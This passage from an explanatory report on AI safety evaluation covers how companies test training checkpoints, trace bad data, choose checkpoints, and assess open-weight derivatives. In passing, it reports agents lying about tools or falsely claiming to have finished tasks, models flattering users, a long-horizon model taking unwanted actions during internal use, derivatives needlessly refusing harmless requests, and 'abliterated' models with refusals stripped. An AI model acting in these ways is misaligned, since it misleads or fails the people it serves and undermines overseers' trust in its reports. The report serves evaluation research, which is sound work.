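They also ranked 15 models from four companies using 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, a tool that creates artificial high-stakes situations, the two rankings correlated at 0.97. This is surprising given that Lum and colleagues found hardly any agreement between their bias tests and writing tasks.

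The two methods may agree because both detect a general tendency toward safe behavior. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less favorable explanation, that Petri's overall score depends mostly on common faults such as invented facts and poor judgment about refusals. The models also came from different generations, and newer ones generally scored better, which makes a high correlation more likely. Under any of these explanations, two tests can agree without predicting the rare, serious failures that Petri was designed to find.

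Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for agent problems, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those for other problems. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few resembled the long tasks that people now give to agents. Newer public data could help, but researchers would first have to check its forecasts against rates in real use, which only the companies can measure.

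## What safety evaluations of early checkpoints can be used for

AI companies already run safety tests on models that are still in training. Anthropic generally evaluates several "snapshots" (checkpoints) of a new model, then judges its risk mainly from the capabilities of the release candidate, with the trend across earlier snapshots as supporting evidence. This priority makes sense because a lot can change between a checkpoint and a product. Early tests also have other uses, which differ in how much testing a developer has to repeat later.

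### Which checkpoints companies test

Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons evaluations tested both the final Mythos 5.1 and an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Unlike a base model, a helpful-only model has been trained to work as an assistant. Testers use it because refusals can hide capability. A model that refuses to answer a question gets a low score even if it could have answered correctly.

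Anthropic considers the snapshot representative but notes that it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and that some faults experts noticed, such as overoptimistic plans, may be more pronounced in it than in the final model. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful changes to the introductory section on training, so the general approach has probably continued.

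The rules on when to retest have changed more. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods), even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months in 2024 because the shorter one risked rushed, lower-quality elicitation, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

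Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analyzed.

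OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability. The Decoder reports that a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. A company can follow the rule for "Critical" capability only if it tests models before development ends. OpenAI also assesses updates separately. In August 2026, for example, it evaluated new versions of two GPT-5.6 models while the July versions remained in use in some products.

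Most such rules are voluntary, although Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for lighter tests at "trigger points" chosen by the developer, such as a stage of development or an amount of training compute, and a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

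### Early warning of dangerous capability

A high score on an early checkpoint proves that the model has the capability, so it justifies immediate action, such as tighter security for the weights or limits on who inside the company may use the model. A low score is provisional because it may only reflect weak elicitation, so developers have to repeat the test after each later stage. This is especially important because improvements increasingly come from post-training, as Bengio and colleagues report.

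A developer can use the score gains of past models to decide when a checkpoint is too close to a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold on some test is 80 points and a checkpoint scores 62. If earlier models gained between 8 and 20 points from this stage to release, the new one could finish between 70 and 82, so the developer should prepare safeguards now.

Such margins are hard to get right. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Mowshowitz raises a related objection to the current biology tests, which is that scores rise modestly with each model and a jump could come without warning. Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to explain what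 score would cross its next threshold.

Even a good capability test measures only part of what determines safety. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign by itself and that the fully trained version refused to, which gave two separate reasons not to worry. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. But if a helpful-only model can do the task, safety depends on the finished model's refusals and filters, which only a test of the finished product can measure.

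### Finding bad training data

A developer can check a suspicious dataset by training one copy of a checkpoint with it and another without it, then comparing the two. This is much cheaper than finding the problem after release. It works best for large effects. If the dataset raises the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 6%, the developer needs about 8,000 prompts per copy for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

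A difference between the copies trained with and without the data shows that the data changed the model, but not that removing the data would improve the finished model. Models trained on text from 4chan were more toxic than models trained without it before post-training, but less toxic afterward. Text about misaligned AI produced a similar reversal. A worrying result at this stage is a reason to post-train both copies and compare them again before deleting any data.

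Equal scores also don't rule out a problem with the data. Among the OLMo 2 copies that refused about equally often after SFT, refusal rates fell by different amounts during DPO. Early tests are more informative about missing knowledge, because a model is unlikely to gain it unless later training data or prompts supply it.

### Tracing a problem to a stage

When a finished model misbehaves, developers can test every saved checkpoint for the same behavior. The earliest checkpoint that fails shows when the problem became visible. This requires early checkpoints, because tests of the final model can't reveal how it behaved at earlier stages of training.

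The stage where a problem appears is not necessarily its only cause, though. An earlier stage may have taught the model an association that had no effect until later training brought it out. To find out, developers can combine different versions of the two stages. In this invented example, the figures are the share of answers that flatter the user:

| | DPO on expert ratings | DPO on user ratings |
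|---|---|---|
| Midtraining mix A | 4% | 6% |
| Midtraining mix B | 5% | 20% |

The user ratings add 15 points of flattery with mix B but only 2 with mix A. The extra 13 points come from the combination, so replacing either the mix or the ratings would remove most of the problem. If the company released the model with mix B and user ratings, its saved checkpoints would not reveal this interaction. They would show the flattery appearing during DPO, so the ratings would seem to be the cause. Arzaghi and colleagues found a similar interaction between the pretrained model and the task data when they reduced gender bias in employment predictions.

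### Choosing between checkpoints: adapt, then test

A developer who has to choose between checkpoints should compare what they become. The experiments on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and refusal all support a procedure along these lines:

1. Choose several plausible post-training recipes, including the planned one and at least one that a customer might add.
2. Apply every recipe to a copy of each checkpoint, with more than one random seed if possible.
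3. Run the same tests before adaptation and after each stage.
4. Report the results for every recipe, with the average, the range and the worst case.
5. Write down a forecast for the finished model, and compare it with the result once the model is in use.

Here is an invented example with two checkpoints. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that a model fulfills, so lower is better.

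| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 8 | 12 |
| SFT and DPO with safety examples | 2 | 6 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning | 7 | 6 |
| SFT and DPO, then a customer's harmless data | 21 | 9 |
| Average after adaptation | 10 | 7 |
| Range after adaptation | 2–21 | 6–9 |

A looks safer than B on the upstream test and after the recipe with safety examples, but B is clearly safer after the customer's fine-tuning. The one-point difference after reasoning training is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 requests.

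Which checkpoint is better depends on how it will be trained later. If the company controls all later training and will use the safety examples, A is better. If customers might fine-tune the model after that, the choice depends on how likely they are to do so. A's rate is 4 points lower than B's without customer fine-tuning but 12 points higher with it, so A has the lower expected rate only if the chance of customer fine-tuning is below 25%. A company worried mainly about the worst case would choose B even if that chance were much lower. The averages in the table don't reflect these differences because they weight all three recipes equally.

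A range from three recipes is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the actual recipe is drawn from the same population as the ones tested. With *n* tested recipes, each of the *n* + 1 results is equally likely to be the worst, so

chance that the actual result is worse than all those tested = 1/(*n* + 1).

If the recipes were random draws, the actual result would have a 25% chance of being worse than all three and a 25% chance of being better than all three, leaving only a 50% chance that it falls inside their range. Raising that to 90% would take nineteen recipes. Real recipes are not random draws, since developers can deliberately include the ones they expect to do most harm. Comparing old forecasts with outcomes is the best way to find out whether the recipes they choose give a wide enough range.

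The procedure requires 18 runs for two checkpoints, three recipes and three seeds. Most of Olmo 3's post-training took about 9 days, so 18 full runs, one after another, would take about 162 days, nearly three times as long as the entire project. Runs with a tenth of the training would take about 16 days in total. But short runs can rank the candidates in the wrong order, as they would have for models that improve at different rates during reinforcement learning. A reasonable compromise is to try shortened recipes on every candidate and reserve full ones for the last two or three candidates.

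Selecting the checkpoint with the best score also makes it look better than it is. If ten equally good checkpoints take a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too favorable on average. The chosen checkpoint needs a new test with different prompts.

### Clearance for release

Safety evaluations of early checkpoints can show a trend and provide a list of past problems to check again, but they can't clear a model for release. That decision has to rest on tests of the final weights with the actual system prompt, filters, tools and settings, using realistic requests such as those used in deployment simulation.

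The settings used in a safety evaluation matter because one model can run in several ways. OpenAI evaluated its August GPT-5.6 models at the lowest reasoning settings available in its products, since these account for the vast majority of use. Testing at these settings is a good way to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a problem, but it can't rule out problems that appear only with longer reasoning. In some open models, longer reasoning raised the rate of unsafe responses. Later updates also need their own tests, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several system-card addenda for the GPT-6 family.

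Testing should still begin before there is a release candidate, because companies use models internally first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

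In this incident, the risk began before release, so testing only at the end would have been too late. But OpenAI's existing tests missed the failures, and running the same tests on more checkpoints would not have helped.

Early testing also saves time when it catches a problem. If Olmo 3's developers had discovered at the end that a problem came from pretraining, fixing it could have meant repeating most of a 56-day project. A problem from post-training would have set them back about 9 days. Starting early also gives experts in human-run exercises time to attempt long tasks with the model. In Anthropic's biology exercises, participants generally worked with the earlier helpful-only snapshot.

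Testing early checkpoints also has less visible drawbacks. Each round takes staff away from improving the tests, which is essentially why Anthropic gave itself more time between rounds. A reassuring early score can also make people less inclined to check again. Companies can limit this effect by setting the date and content of the next test before they see the first result.

### Open-weight models

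A company that publishes a model's weights can't carry out the last step, because it doesn't control the finished products. Anyone can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals or change the prompt, so even the company's final release is an early checkpoint relative to those products.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured this in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They selected well-documented derivatives with varied purposes and training methods from a pool of about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models. They tested each on 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusals of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows how far each derivative's scores moved from those of the developer's own assistant version, rounded to whole points. Positive numbers are improvements, so in the third column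 they mean fewer needless refusals.

| Derivative | Safety | Cyber safety | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14 | −30 | −1 | −12 |
| APIGen-FC | −1 | −5 | −1 | −9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −6 | +4 | −2 | −12 |
| Abliterated | −2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| code-instruct | −3 | −2 | +13 | −12 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6 | +12 | −1 | −5 |
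| CyberXP_Agent | −2 | +16 | +10 | −10 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13 | −16 | −9 | −17 |
| DynaGuard | 0 | −4 | −23 | −14 |
| hh_harmful | −3 | +3 | −19 | −6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18 | +8 | −30 | −1 |

The published average for Llama shows a loss of 4.8 points in cyber safety, but it includes the original base model, which is not a derivative of the assistant version. Without the base model, the average loss is only 0.6 points. The assistant's score is therefore close to the family average, but it predicts individual derivatives poorly. The seven cyber scores differ from the assistant's by 10 points on average, with large gains and losses that nearly cancel out.

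One upstream score gives the same forecast for all these derivatives, but they differ because of what other people did to the model afterward. A better test of the original would not predict those differences. The developer could report an average change and a range, but with seven derivatives there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the next comparable one is worse than all of them. For a popular model with thousands of derivatives, some will almost certainly fall outside the range.

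Some changes were more consistent. All eleven derivatives lost general ability, and all four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests. The Llama derivatives did not show the same pattern of refusals, so a correction learned from one family could be wrong for another. The sample is small and deliberately varied, so it is better evidence of what can happen to derivatives than of how often it happens.

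A safety score can also improve because a model refuses more often, even when requests are harmless. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18 points on harmful requests but lost 30 on harmless ones, which suggests that this was mostly what changed. A derivative's description is not a reliable substitute for testing either. The derivative called "abliterated", which usually means that someone has tried to remove a model's refusals, lost only 2 points of safety, far less than Aegis-SFT-DPO.

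Han and Takahashi compared each derivative's internal refusal direction with the original's. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in the Llama family, but it was only weakly related to the overall loss across the four kinds of test. Among the Qwen derivatives, Sushi-Coder and DynaGuard had the largest overall losses, even though their refusal directions stayed very close to the original's.

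An open-weight developer can still use the adapt-then-test procedure, include careless and hostile fine-tuning among the recipes, and publish the tests and all results. This would warn users about weaknesses they might otherwise discover in their own products. The company that deploys a derivative then has to test it, because that company is the first to know both the final weights and the intended use.

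Developers could also publish a repair. Han and Takahashi calculated a safety direction once from each original assistant and used it to make a small change to the weights of its derivatives, without further training. In the Llama family, this raised safety by about 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 points lost (both averages include the base model). They measured the gain on new prompts from the same benchmarks used to calculate the direction, so it may be smaller on other requests. In the Qwen family, safety gains came with more needless refusals and a greater loss of general ability than in the Llama family, so each repaired model would need retesting.
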